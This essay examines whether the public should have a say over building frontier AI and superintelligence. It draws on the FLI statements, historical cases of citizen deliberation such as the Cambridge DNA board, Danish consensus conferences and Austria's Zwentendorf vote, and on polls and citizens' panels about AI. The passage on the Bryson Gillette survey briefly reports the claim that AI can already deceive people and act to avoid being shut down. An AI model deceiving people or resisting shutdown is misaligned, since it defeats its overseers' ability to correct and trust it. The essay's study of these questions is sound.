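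Two public appeals have made the legitimacy argument about AI. One of them, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023), called on developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It warned of losing control of civilization and added, "Such decisions must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders." More than 31,000 people signed, but the developers did not pause.

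The letter objected to who was making the decisions about AI, but mostly proposed handing them to other specialists rather than to the public. It wanted AI companies and independent experts to spend the six months writing safety rules, and asked developers to work with policymakers on new regulators. Citizens would have had time to adapt but no particular role.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 gives the public a more definite role. Its proposed ban would end only once scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and only with "strong public buy-in". More than 71,000 people have signed the statement, including political opponents such as Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser.

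The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the proposal, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" because it simply required adequate safety measures (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). That is true of the first condition, but the second would keep the ban in place if the public did not want a superintelligence, even one that scientists had proved safe. People might reasonably refuse a safe superintelligence because they did not want to lose their work or did not want its owner to have so much power.

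The statement also changes what happens when people cannot agree. Suppose 40% of the public favors building superintelligence, 40% opposes it and 20% is unsure. Developers are currently free to go ahead, but under the statement they would have to wait. Its supporters can argue that a society can lift a ban later but may not be able to undo a superintelligence. That argument is weaker if a ban would let a hostile country build one first.

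The phrase "strong public buy-in" is vague because the statement does not specify a country, a level of support or a way of measuring it. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the institute, said that AI developers had not asked humanity for permission, whereas "We did", but the institute had polled Americans, and a poll mostly records first reactions. Buy-in that justifies a decision this large should come from something closer to Cohen's ideal, such as citizens' assemblies in several countries followed by votes in their legislatures.

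### Whether citizens know enough

Most citizens could not explain how a language model works, but James O'Sullivan, a lecturer at University College Cork, argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that they don't need to. People can debate transport policy without understanding engines, he says, and they can decide whether the police should use software to predict crimes without knowing how programmers trained it.

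His reply works well for predictive policing, where people mostly disagree about fairness and privacy. It is less convincing for superintelligence, because a sensible decision depends partly on how likely developers are to lose control, which is a technical question. Citizens would have to rely on experts for that estimate, but an expert who puts the danger at 5% has no special authority to say whether 5% is acceptable. The 2025 statement divides the work in roughly this way, with scientists judging whether developers can control the technology and the public judging whether to have it.

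Leaving everything to experts has its own dangers. Collingridge thought experts tend to be too optimistic about technologies when they work for the large organizations that promote them. Genus and Stirling recount his example of the top authority on lead in the 1930s, whose findings resulted in a mistaken limit for safe exposure because so few other researchers studied the subject. AI has more independent researchers, but many of the people who know most about frontier models work for the companies that sell them. Experts also disagree widely about how dangerous AI is, so citizens or politicians still have to decide whom to believe.

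O'Sullivan would object to part of the 2025 statement too. He thinks talk of superintelligence and extinction helps companies present themselves as humanity's guardians and makes public debate look like a luxury. The statement's supporters fear the same companies but see the danger of extinction as a reason for more public control. The legitimacy argument does not depend on who is right about extinction, because O'Sullivan bases his version on AI that already affects people's jobs, welfare payments and treatment by the police.

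### What delay would cost

If powerful AI would speed up medicine, delaying it could mean that more people die. About 60 million people die each year, so if a superintelligence could prevent one death in ten, each year of delay would mean about six million more deaths. Supporters of a pause should not ignore this possibility.

But about eight billion people are alive today, so a one-year delay would prevent more deaths than it caused if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points, even without counting future generations. Someone who thinks the risk is 10% and expects a year of safety work to remove a hundredth of it would favor the delay, but someone who thinks the risk is one in 10,000 would not, since even removing it entirely would save fewer than a million lives on average.

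*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches a similar result with a model of economic growth. In the model, a planner who cares about everyone's welfare would give up a substantial share of consumption to remove an extinction risk that seems almost negligible. The planner would give up the most when AI was expected to bring fast growth and the planner cared a lot about the future, because extinction would then destroy more. This doesn't show that a delay would be worthwhile, since the planner can remove the risk by giving up consumption, whereas a real government can't be sure that a delay would reduce it.

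The number of deaths a ban would lead to also depends on what it covers. The 2025 statement would prohibit only superintelligence, and several signatories said they wanted AI tools for curing diseases to continue. If such tools can do most of the medical work, a ban would lead to far fewer than six million deaths a year. A broader halt, such as one on all data centers, would lead to more deaths and be harder to defend.

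Another objection is that only one country would be put at a disadvantage. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank that Roussel and colleagues quote, wrote that a unilateral moratorium would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China". In the example with the rival, this would mean that q is high and that losing does great harm. But companies can keep working while a citizens' assembly meets, and only a decision to pause would give the rival an advantage.

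### Elected governments and early guesses

Representative democracies already make hard decisions through elections and legislatures. American voters elected Donald Trump in 2024 on a platform that promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, so the repeal had a democratic basis even if few people voted for him because of it. A legislature that studied superintelligence and voted to allow it would also have a strong claim to legitimacy, even without a citizens' assembly.

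That is a good argument against assemblies that overrule parliaments, but not against ones that advise them. Elected governments have left most decisions about what to train to company boards, and an election gives voters one choice to cover hundreds of issues. An assembly could tell lawmakers what informed citizens think about what AI companies should train. Its advice would matter most when politicians were hearing mainly from companies that had already spent the money.

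Early debate also has to rely on guesses, as Collingridge's dilemma implies. A citizens' assembly in 2019 would probably have missed much of what mattered about chatbots. But Croy points out that ignorance comes in degrees. Nobody in 1908 could foresee what cars would do to cities, but by 1990 decades of experience with other cars let people say a good deal about the likely effects of electric ones. The next frontier models are more like the electric car. They will be more capable than today's, but people already know that such models can write malicious code, replace some kinds of work and behave in ways their developers did not intend. Superintelligence is harder to predict, but people can still decide through debate what evidence developers would need to produce before building it.

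Speed is a more serious problem. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) argues that traditional deliberation is ill-equipped for the speed and complexity of AI. An assembly that met for six months could easily hear evidence about models that were out of date by the time it reported. It would do better to recommend conditions for all models, such as outside tests before release, than to judge particular ones. Collingridge wanted debate to continue for as long as people used a technology, which would also let citizens correct their early guesses.

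The question must also be narrow enough to answer. *Social Control of Technological Risks* gives AI as an example of a label that covers technologies with very different risks, which leads to polarized arguments and poorly targeted rules. An assembly would be unlikely to produce anything useful if asked whether AI is good, but it could do much more if asked whether, and on what conditions, a government should subsidize a data center for training systems more capable than any that exist now.

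## How the public has decided on earlier technologies

Governments have involved citizens in decisions about new technologies, sometimes early and sometimes very late. Residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, reviewed a type of genetic research while Harvard University was still planning a laboratory for it. A panel of Danes examined gene technology while their parliament was deciding how to fund it. Austrians voted on a nuclear power plant that was ready to start, and the British debated genetically modified (GM) crops that were already growing in field trials. The public decided the outcome in Austria and, largely, in Cambridge. Its influence in Denmark and Britain is harder to trace.

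### Cambridge halts an experiment

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. Some feared that an altered microbe might escape and spread disease. On June 23, 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) released safety guidelines for this work, with four levels of laboratory containment from P1 to P4. Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory, the second most secure kind.

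The Cambridge City Council held its first public hearing on the plan that same day. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reports that at a second hearing, on July 7, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments. The council also voted to create a review board.

The city manager chose the members. He rejected advice to combine supporters and opponents of the research with a few neutral citizens because he thought this would set the members against one another, according to a letter from the City of Cambridge (1976). He appointed residents instead. Cambridge Day lists a nun who worked as a nurse, a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company, an urban development scholar and a physician, and adds that no member had experience of biology research. (The newspaper counts seven members, but the manager's list has nine.) The city asked the members to consider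 whether P3 research there could harm public health, not whether genetic engineering was good for humanity.

The board met twice a week for four months and heard both sides, as a jury would. In December it agreed that the research should go ahead under the NIH guidelines with some extra restrictions. The council made these proposals law on February 7, 1977, as Dalton reported in *City Council Approves DNA Research*. Going by the dates of the two votes, the halt lasted seven months, although The Harvard Crimson's *Town Gown Relations* puts it at nine. Harvard went on building its laboratories, so it did not lose its investment because of the delay.

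Scientists on both sides respected the result. George Wald, who opposed the research, and Matthew Meselson, who supported it, both told The Harvard Crimson that the board had impressed them. The city also kept watching the laboratories through a new Biohazards Committee. *DNA Panel Hears Advice, Ponders Goals* (Dahl, 1977) describes three members of the old board advising the committee on how to monitor them.

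According to Cambridge Day, supporters of the research had both the data and the more polished argument. A lay board could have trouble telling which had persuaded it. Later experience supported this board's judgment, since the feared epidemics never came and the NIH began to relax its guidelines in 1978.

### Denmark's consensus conference

The Danish Board of Technology, a public body set up by a 1985 law, held the first consensus conference in 1987. Hendriks (2005), in *Lay Citizen Deliberations*, traces the idea to American conferences, begun in 1977, where expert panels assessed medical technologies. The Danes put ordinary citizens on the panel instead and had experts answer their questions.

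The board's own description, which appears in the Co-Intelligence Institute's *Consensus Conference*, dates from 2002, so the first conference may have differed in some details. The standard method has six steps:

1. Members of parliament may ask for a conference several months before they have to deal with an issue, as *Consensus Conferences* explains. A management committee then defines the subject and draws up a list of experts.
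2. The board invites about 1,000 randomly chosen adults. From those who want to take part, it selects 14 who differ in age, sex, education, occupation and home region.
3. The panel spends two weekends studying the subject. It writes the questions for the conference and helps to choose the experts.
4. On the first day of the conference, 12 to 15 experts answer those questions in public.
5. On the second morning the panel and the audience question the experts further. The panel then writes its report, looking for wording that every member can accept.
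6. On the third day the panel presents the report. Experts may correct factual errors but cannot change the panel's opinions. The report then goes to members of parliament.

The citizens spend seven days on the subject, including both weekends, and have more control over the discussion than witnesses at a public hearing. But the organizers keep a good deal of power. Marris notes in *Between Consensus and Citizens* that the management committee picks both the people who take part in the preparatory sessions and the experts the panel can choose from.

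The panel is also too small to represent the country statistically. If one Dane in ten holds some view, about 23% of randomly drawn panels of 14 will include nobody who holds it. *The Danish Consensus Conference* (2026), a critical review of the format, explains that agreement is supposed to come from discussion rather than bargaining or a majority vote. That can produce a thoughtful report, but it can also pressure a lone dissenter to accept wording that hides the disagreement.

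### What the Danish parliament did

The 1987 conference is said to have changed the law. The Open University's *Consensus conference on plant biotechnology* tells students that a lay panel advised against government funding for genetic modification and that parliament endorsed the advice. Other accounts say only that parliament decided after the conference to exclude animal gene technology from a research program.

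Parliament's records confirm the narrower version, with one exception. In November 1986 the education minister, Bertel Haarder, proposed a biotechnology program worth 500 million kroner over four years. The text of the proposal, Folketinget's *Forslag til folketingsbeslutning om iværksættelse af et bioteknologisk forsknings- og udviklingsprogram* (1986), includes livestock among eight subjects for research. On May 7, 1987, the parliamentary committee on research ruled out support for the genetic manipulation of humans and higher animals, but its report, Folketinget's *Betænkning over Forslag til folketingsbeslutning* (1987), allowed experiments on animal cells. Parliament passed the amended program on May 21 by 103 votes to 6, so most gene technology remained eligible for public money.

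Nothing in the final debate shows that the conference caused the exclusion. According to the transcript, Folketinget's *Anden (sidste) behandling af beslutningsforslag nr. B 44* (1987), only one speaker mentioned the conference. Elisabeth Bruun Olesen, a Left Socialist, said the board had just held it, and that people there had disagreed about gene technology but shared their doubts. She wanted a proper public debate before parliament paid for anything, and her party voted against the program. If "just" meant after May 7, the conference came too late to affect the committee's wording.

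Jytte Hilden, a Social Democrat, explained the exclusion differently. She credited it partly to the time members had had to discuss the program, and recalled countless meetings around the country where the thought of fantasy animals terrified audiences. Danes were already wary by then. *Denmark* (Toft, 1996) reports that a heated public debate had led to a 1986 law that virtually banned the release of genetically modified organisms. The public probably influenced the research program, but the conference may have contributed little to that.

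The use of the money was less open than the dates suggest. Haarder had invited researchers to apply and closed applications before parliament saw the proposal. Hilden complained that the grants looked almost settled and needed only parliament's push of a button. She threatened to send the bill back to committee, and withdrew the threat only when Haarder assured members that newly eligible projects would compete on equal terms with the old ones.

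Later conferences have a better claim to influence. The board credits them with prompting new regulation, such as a ban on using gene tests in hiring and insurance. Joss (1998) surveyed and interviewed members of parliament for *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment* and concluded that such participation should aid political decisions instead of replacing them. According to Participedia, more than 20 conferences took place before the government dissolved the board in 2011, leaving a private foundation to continue the work.

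### Austria votes on a finished plant

Austria began building a nuclear power plant at Zwentendorf, on the Danube, in the early 1970s and had completed it by 1978. According to Meadows (1987), the plant cost 8 billion schillings to build and was the first of six planned. Opponents had organized a campaign with up to half a million members. Nonument's *Nuclear Power Plant Zwentendorf* credits their protests, which included a hunger strike outside parliament, with forcing Chancellor Bruno Kreisky to hold a referendum.

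Austria's parliament passed a law in July 1978 to allow the Zwentendorf nuclear plant to start, and voters decided in November whether that law should take effect. They rejected it by 1,606,308 votes to 1,576,839, a margin of less than one percentage point, according to Zwentendorf Nuclear Power Plant's *The year 1978*. If 15,000 of those who voted against the law had voted for it, the plant would have opened. House of Austrian History reports a turnout of 64%.

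The result of Austria's 1978 referendum was binding, according to Nuclear Monitor's *The unique features about Austria 1978 Referendum on Nuclear Power* (1998), and that December parliament banned nuclear power. The owners of the Zwentendorf plant gave up in 1985, but Kreisky and the government after his looked for ways to start it until the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. Zwentendorf Nuclear Power Plant's *After the referendum* estimates the total cost, including years of maintenance and the liquidation, at 14 billion schillings, or about €1 billion.

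This is the strongest evidence in the four cases that a society can reverse a decision after it has spent the money. It is also a good argument for asking the public sooner, because a vote in 1970 could have saved most of the 14 billion. The actual vote came too late for the first plant but in time for the other five.

The referendum is weaker evidence about public deliberation. Everyone could vote, but nobody had to hear the other side first. Kreisky had also hinted that he might resign if he lost, which gave supporters of the opposition a reason to vote no whatever they thought of nuclear power. With such a small margin, those votes may have decided the result. (He stayed, and won the next election.)

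### GM Nation?

In 2001 the British government's advisory commission on agricultural biotechnology called for a public debate before the government decided whether to let farmers grow GM crops commercially. The government had been testing the crops on farms since 1998 to see how growing them affected wildlife. Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues, the debate's official evaluators, describe what followed in *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives* (2005).

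In November 2002 the organizers held nine workshops to find out how people thought about genetically modified (GM) crops. The main debate, "GM Nation?", ran for six weeks in June and July 2003. There were six large national meetings, about 40 hosted by local authorities and other big organizations, and more than 600 smaller local ones, all open to the public. About 20,000 people took part, and the organizers received 36,553 completed questionnaires, each with 13 questions about attitudes to GM crops.

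The organizers also recruited 77 people to reflect the population and divided them into ten small groups. Each group met twice, and in the two weeks between meetings its members looked into GM crops and kept diaries. The organizers set up these groups to check whether the volunteers at the open meetings thought like everyone else.

Responses at the public meetings and in the questionnaires were overwhelmingly hostile to GM crops. But the evaluators concluded that the debate had exaggerated the strength of anti-GM feeling, according to FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004). The evaluators' own survey of the public, reported in GMWatch's *Debates on GM criticised*, showed more divided opinion. While 85% of respondents thought that people did not know enough about the long-term health effects, 45% expected future benefits for consumers and 56% thought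 the crops could help developing countries.

Having a large number of volunteers does not solve this problem. Suppose one person in ten strongly opposes GM crops, and one in 100 of these opponents fills in a questionnaire, compared with one in 2,000 of everyone else. A population of a million would return 1,000 questionnaires from strong opponents and 450 from the rest. A tenth of the public would supply 69% of the answers, and that share would be the same with ten times as many questionnaires.

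The 77 recruits could have corrected the impression given by the open meetings, but The Open University describes a dispute over how to use their results. The organizers first presented the small groups as evidence that people at the open meetings were not completely different from the wider public. After critics questioned this, the organizers put more weight on how the recruits' views had changed. On the whole, the recruits had become more doubtful about GM crops as they learned more, although scientists often expect information to reassure people. However, 77 people are too few to give a reliable estimate for a whole country.

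*On evaluating the GM Nation?* (Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues, 2006) recounts that the government had promised to take the public's views into account along with expert advice. In March 2004 ministers approved one GM maize, with conditions, and refused GM beet and oilseed rape. They relied mainly on the farm trials, which had found more harm to wildlife from the beet and rape. The maize's developer, Bayer, withdrew it within weeks because the conditions made it unprofitable. Public hostility may have made ministers stricter and Bayer less willing to persist, but the trials alone could explain most of the decision.

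### Why some debates had more influence

The table compares the features that might explain the different results.

| | Investment at the time | The question | Who took part | Who had to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | Harvard had planned a laboratory | Is this research a danger to the city's health? | Residents whom the city manager chose | The council, which had halted the work |
| Denmark | Parliament had not approved the program, but applications were in | How should industry and agriculture use gene technology? | A small lay panel | Nobody, though parliament received the report |
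| Austria | The plant was complete | Should the plant start? | All voters | Parliament, because the vote was binding |
| Britain | Companies had developed the crops | What does the public think about GM? | Mostly volunteers | Ministers, who had promised only to listen |

The cases differ most clearly in what happened if officials ignored the public. In Cambridge the research stayed on hold until the council acted, so Harvard had as much reason as its critics to want the board to finish. In Austria the law would have been void if officials had ignored the public. British ministers could decide as they liked, whatever the public said. The debate's steering board listed an impact on government as one sign of success, but it could not ensure one.

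A promise made in advance can have a similar effect. In 2004 the government of British Columbia, Canada, asked a citizens' assembly to recommend a voting system and promised a referendum on its recommendation. The government held the referendum, but the proposal won 57.7% of the vote, short of the 60% the government had required.

A defined question also helps. The Cambridge board could say whether an experiment was safe enough to allow, and the council could write its answer into law. The British organizers let the public frame the issues, which brought out concerns that experts had neglected but produced no clear instruction. But narrow questions give a lot of power to whoever writes them. Cambridge residents who objected to altering life at all could not say so through the board.

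People need good evidence before a public discussion ends. The British government published its scientific review of GM crops a few days after the GM Nation? debate closed, and the farm trial results came out in October. Thousands of people had debated the crops without the findings that ministers later used to decide. The Danish method works better here because the panel writes the questions and the experts must answer them in person.

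Random selection seems to matter less for influence than its supporters might expect. The city manager picked the board in Cambridge, and the Austrian referendum involved no selection. Random selection matters more when an organizer wants to claim that a small group speaks for the public, as the British organizers did. It also protects against an official picking members to get a convenient answer, which Cambridge's city manager could have done.

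### What studies of citizens' assemblies find

Four famous cases could easily mislead, because people remember the debates that led to something. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, collected nearly 300 deliberative exercises for a 2020 report. Among the 55 with information on what happened next, public authorities had carried out more than half of the recommendations in 42 (76%) and none of them in six. That 76% may overstate how often authorities follow the advice, because they have more reason to publish their successes. If they had ignored the advice in all the exercises without this information, the share would be about 15%. Many of the exercises also dealt with local matters that were much easier to settle than the future of an industry.

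As Denmark shows, a match between a panel's advice and policy does not prove influence either, because the government may already have been planning the same thing. Researchers can judge influence better when they know what officials intended beforehand and whether those officials used the panel's arguments.

Governments do not always keep their promises to act on what citizens recommend, as happened in France. In 2019 and 2020, 150 citizens chosen by lot worked for nine months on ways to cut greenhouse gas emissions and made 149 proposals. President Emmanuel Macron had said he would put them forward "without filter", but his government dropped or softened many of them. In 2021, the participants rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10 on average.

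There is better evidence that deliberation changes participants' opinions. In 2019 researchers brought more than 500 American voters together for a long weekend to discuss five national issues, and asked them and a control group the same questions. Compared with the control group, Republicans and Democrats who took part moved closer together on many of the most divisive proposals and came to dislike each other less. This suggests that political discussion need not make people more extreme, at least when moderators run it and participants hear opposing arguments.

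It is harder to show that these changes last or reach anyone else. Ramon van der Does and Vincent Jacquet reviewed 60 studies of long-term effects on participants and effects on non-participants, and found that the evidence for most of these effects was tentative. An assembly may therefore show what informed citizens would think without changing what the rest of the country thinks, and a government that acts on its advice may still face voters who have never heard the arguments.

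### Decisions without a rival

None of the four publics had to consider that a hostile power might gain from delay. Competition did come up in Denmark, where Haarder told parliament that many other countries were investing in biotechnology and that it would be stupid to waste Denmark's advantages. According to the House of Austrian History's *Preventing the Nuclear Power Plant*, promoters of Zwentendorf argued that nuclear power would protect Austria from blackmail by oil suppliers. But the Danes would lose exports if they waited too long, and the Austrians could get their electricity from other sources.

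The Cambridge case most resembled a race, because biologists everywhere were competing to clone useful genes. Harvard may have lost some talent because of the halt. Tom Maniatis, who became a leading figure in the field, left and continued his work elsewhere, partly because of the dispute. The case also shows the limits of a local decision, since laboratories in other cities could go on with the same experiments, and a dangerous microbe that escaped from one of them could still have reached Cambridge.

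The Soviet Union began a secret program in the early 1970s to use genetic engineering in biological weapons. The review board knew nothing about it and had no duty to consider national security, so it could spend four months on the safety of one kind of laboratory. A citizens' assembly on frontier AI would have to consider a rival from its first day, and much of the best evidence about the rival's work would be secret.

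## What people say when they are asked about AI

Pollsters have asked Americans about the possibility that a rival might gain from delay, which the Cambridge review board could ignore. Large majorities want safety rules even if AI develops more slowly, but opinion is more divided when that could mean falling behind other countries. Citizens' panels on AI have mostly discussed how AI systems should behave, not whether anyone should build them. Voters in dozens of American towns came closer to that second question in November 2026, when they decided whether to allow data centers.

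### Safety rules or speed

In April and May 2025, Gallup asked American adults to choose between two priorities for the government. One was to keep rules that make AI safe and protect people's data, at the price of slower progress. The other was to develop AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer rules. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report that 80% chose the rules, 9% chose speed and 11% were unsure. Support for the rules was 88% among Democrats and 79% among Republicans.

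Gallup's partner was the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that Eric Schmidt founded to strengthen the United States in its technological competition with China. The think tank had no obvious interest in finding so little enthusiasm for developing AI quickly. But the question combined two subjects, so people who mainly wanted companies to protect their personal data had to give the same answer as people who feared losing control of a superintelligence. Gallup also did not say which rules it meant or how much slower AI would develop.

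In the same survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. This is consistent with the first result, because people can want a US lead and still put safety first. For *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), Gallup and its partner surveyed 3,152 adults in June 2026 and found that trust in AI was still low and that optimism about its effect on jobs and the economy had fallen.

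More recent polls show similar views. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, reports that 86% of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and that 9% would not. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a September poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, in which 64% said AI was developing too quickly and 8% said too slowly. Among Democrats, 76% said too quickly, compared with 54% of Republicans.

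### How many people want a pause

How many people say they want to stop AI development depends heavily on the other answers available. The polling firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute between September 29 and October 5, 2025. When respondents rated an immediate pause on advanced AI by itself, 64% supported it. They could also support other approaches, and 73% backed slow, heavily regulated development, which is hard to combine with a pause.

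In September 2026, the Politico Poll asked more than 2,000 adults whether to pause AI development or continue it for its potential benefits. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that 48% wanted a pause. Quinnipiac offered four options in the same month, and only 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. Another 47% wanted to slow down. Many people who choose a pause when the only other option is to continue probably want something milder.

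The AI Policy Institute, which studies and polls on the regulation of advanced AI, found a similar pattern within a single survey of 1,007 likely voters in June 2026. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) reports that voters preferred a temporary ban on more powerful systems to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the same ban by 66% to 21%. Quoted separately, these results could be used to support opposite claims about whether the public wants a ban. Together, they suggest that most voters object to leaving companies unregulated and would accept further development under strict rules.

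Roussel and colleagues use another figure from the Bryson Gillette survey, also 64%, as evidence that the public would support a moratorium on superintelligence. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) shows that this figure combines the 30% who thought nobody should ever develop "superhuman" AI with about 34% who would allow it once developers had shown it was safe. Roussel and colleagues slightly misdescribe it as the share of Americans who think nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe, although the 30% would keep a ban even after scientists had solved the safety problem.

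Roussel and colleagues also say that a Reuters/Ipsos poll corroborated the 64%. The poll they cite, from May 2023, instead asked whether AI threatens humanity, and 61% said yes. People can see a threat and still want development to continue, perhaps because they fear another country's AI more.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, published the survey in the same month as its 2025 statement. Respondents read that many researchers expect expert-level AI to lead to superhuman AI within months or even weeks, which could have alarmed them. They also read that supporters expected enormous benefits, and 59% of respondents called competition with other countries a good reason to build superhuman AI. A similar result from a later poll by someone else would be more convincing. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026)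 reports that more than half of American voters in an October 2026 study opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

Bryson Gillette also tested what people knew about current AI. Among those who scored highest, 77% thought the risk of AI becoming impossible to control was a good reason not to build superhuman AI, compared with 52% of those who scored lowest. One way to score well was to say that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down. People who believe those things are likely to be more worried, so the test partly measured worry. The gap therefore doesn't show that learning about AI makes people more cautious.

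### What changes when the question mentions China

In three polls, Americans were asked to weigh caution against their country's position in the AI race. A Fox News poll, which Balara (2025) reported in December, contrasted careful development with rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. In April 2026, the polling company Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters whether they wanted stricter rules even if China might take the lead, and Swartz describes their answers in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. Respondents to the Politico Poll were asked whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce the risk of AI destroying humanity (Goddard, 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*).

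| Poll | What caution might cost | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025, in Vigers and Lall | Slower development | 80% for caution, 9% for speed |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Slower development | 86% for caution, 9% against |
| Fox News, December 2025, in Balara | An opportunity to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% for caution, 20% for speed |
| Change Research, April 2026, in Swartz | The American lead, to China | A majority for caution |
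| Politico, September 2026, in Goddard | Falling behind other countries | Split |

Just naming China doesn't seem to make people less cautious. Fox News found about as much support for caution as Gallup had, but twice as much support for speed. Opinion was most evenly split in the Politico Poll, where respondents were asked to accept that their country might fall behind. Change Research described a similar loss to respondents but still found that a majority wanted stricter rules. Even among Republicans, more people supported those rules than opposed them.

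These comparisons are rough because the polls covered different groups of people at different times. A better test would be to ask two random halves of one sample the same question, mentioning China to only one half. That would show how much mentioning China changes people's answers, but not whether they would stick to those answers if China did pull ahead.

When people do not have to choose, they rank competition fairly low. In the Associated Press poll, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). In a June survey of 3,488 adults, 43% thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI (Pew Research Center, *What Americans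 think about the global AI race*, 2026). That included 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats, and people aged 65 or over were more than twice as likely to say so as those under 30.

Many Americans are also mistaken about which country leads in AI. The best public American models were roughly three to eight months ahead of China's, but Pew found that only 12% of Americans thought the United States was more advanced in developing AI, while 36% thought China was. Another 18% thought the two were equal, and 33% were not sure. Years of warnings about falling behind may have contributed to the mistake, but Pew did not ask people where they got the idea.

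This makes answers about giving up the lead harder to interpret, because someone who thinks China is already ahead may see no lead to protect, or may feel more need to hurry. A citizens' assembly could show its members the measurements before asking what they would risk to stay ahead.

### Other countries and other questions

People in China tell pollsters that they are much more optimistic about AI than Americans are. In an Ipsos survey cited in Stanford University's AI Index for 2025, 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans and 36% of people in the Netherlands. The Chinese respondents were internet users, who tend to be richer and more urban than the population as a whole, and some may have been reluctant to criticize a technology their government promotes. Ipsos also asked about products rather than the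 AI race, so the survey can't show whether the Chinese public would accept a slower pace in return for safety. People who like their translation app might still want strict tests for a much more powerful system.

A survey in several countries by the polling firm Public First found that people outside the United States also tended to see China as ahead in AI, according to *People around the world see a winner on AI* (2026).

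Pollsters rarely ask who should pay for AI. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) did, and found that 46.5% of Americans supported federal funding for AI research and 52.1% supported industry funding. That is much less agreement than on safety rules. But "AI research" could mean a university's work on detecting cancer as easily as a company's next frontier model, so the answers are weak evidence of whether people support funding the most powerful systems.

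The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation tried to get more considered answers in the summer of 2025, when it surveyed 1,202 adults on five proposals in Congress to regulate AI. Respondents found the argument that regulation could harm innovation fairly convincing, but majorities in both parties still favored all five proposals. This is some evidence that people continue to support regulation after considering an argument against it. However, respondents did not discuss the proposals with one another, as they would have in a citizens' panel.

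### What citizens' panels have discussed

In October 2023, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss AI chatbots. They met online in small groups, questioned experts, and answered the same questionnaire before and after. By the end, majorities in each country thought AI had had a positive impact. Most participants also thought it was acceptable for chatbots to use past conversations to improve their answers, and to behave like humans, as long as users knew about it.

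Those answers are useful to a company designing a chatbot, but Meta had already decided to build one, and nobody asked the participants whether it should train a more capable model. The condition that users should know what the chatbot is doing also fits easily with Meta's business, because telling users is much cheaper than leaving out a feature.

Belgium took a broader approach when it held the presidency of the Council of the European Union in 2024. The government invited 60 residents chosen by lot to spend three weekends between February and April discussing what they wanted from AI in Europe, and they produced nine key messages for politicians. Unlike Meta's participants, they could discuss who should benefit from AI and what it should never do. But the panel had limited influence on the AI Act, because EU negotiators had agreed on it in December 2023 and the European Parliament approved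 it in March 2024, while the panel was still meeting. The members could still influence how governments applied the law, or what they did next.

Stanford's lab organized another forum in late 2025 with several companies, including Meta and Microsoft. People in the United States and India discussed AI agents, which can carry out tasks such as making purchases for their users. Participants were more comfortable with agents doing routine work than making medical or financial decisions, where they wanted people to stay involved. Because the results applied to a whole industry, they were harder for a single company to shape than those of Meta's forum. But this forum too was about how people wanted agents to work, and companies were already selling them.

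Participants in these exercises never had to decide whether companies should build more capable frontier models or whether governments should help pay for them. The Belgian panel was the freest to raise the subject, but it had no specific project to accept or reject. The polls show what people say about a pause before they have studied it, and the views the panels formed after study are about AI products. Nobody yet knows what a representative group would say about the next frontier model after hearing the best arguments for racing and for waiting.

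### Consultation without power

In her 1969 essay "A Ladder of Citizen Participation", the American planner Sherry Arnstein called participation without power "an empty and frustrating process for the powerless". Mona Sloane and colleagues made a similar criticism of machine learning in 2020, warning of "participation-washing". On this view, a company that consults the public gains a reputation for listening while keeping every important decision for itself.

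AI companies have been fairly open about keeping the power to decide. In 2023 OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in collecting public views on how AI should behave, but said it did not intend the results to be binding for now. The companies say consultation has still changed their products. In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge its models' answers and compared their views with its own rules. It adopted some of the changes this comparison suggested and rejected or postponed others.

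In a 2023 experiment, Anthropic went further and trained a small research model on principles for a chatbot that about 1,000 Americans had proposed and voted on. Roughly half of these principles overlapped with the company's own. In tests, the model showed less social bias than one trained on the company's principles and was about as good at language and mathematics. The public did determine how this model behaved, but it was not the model Anthropic sold.

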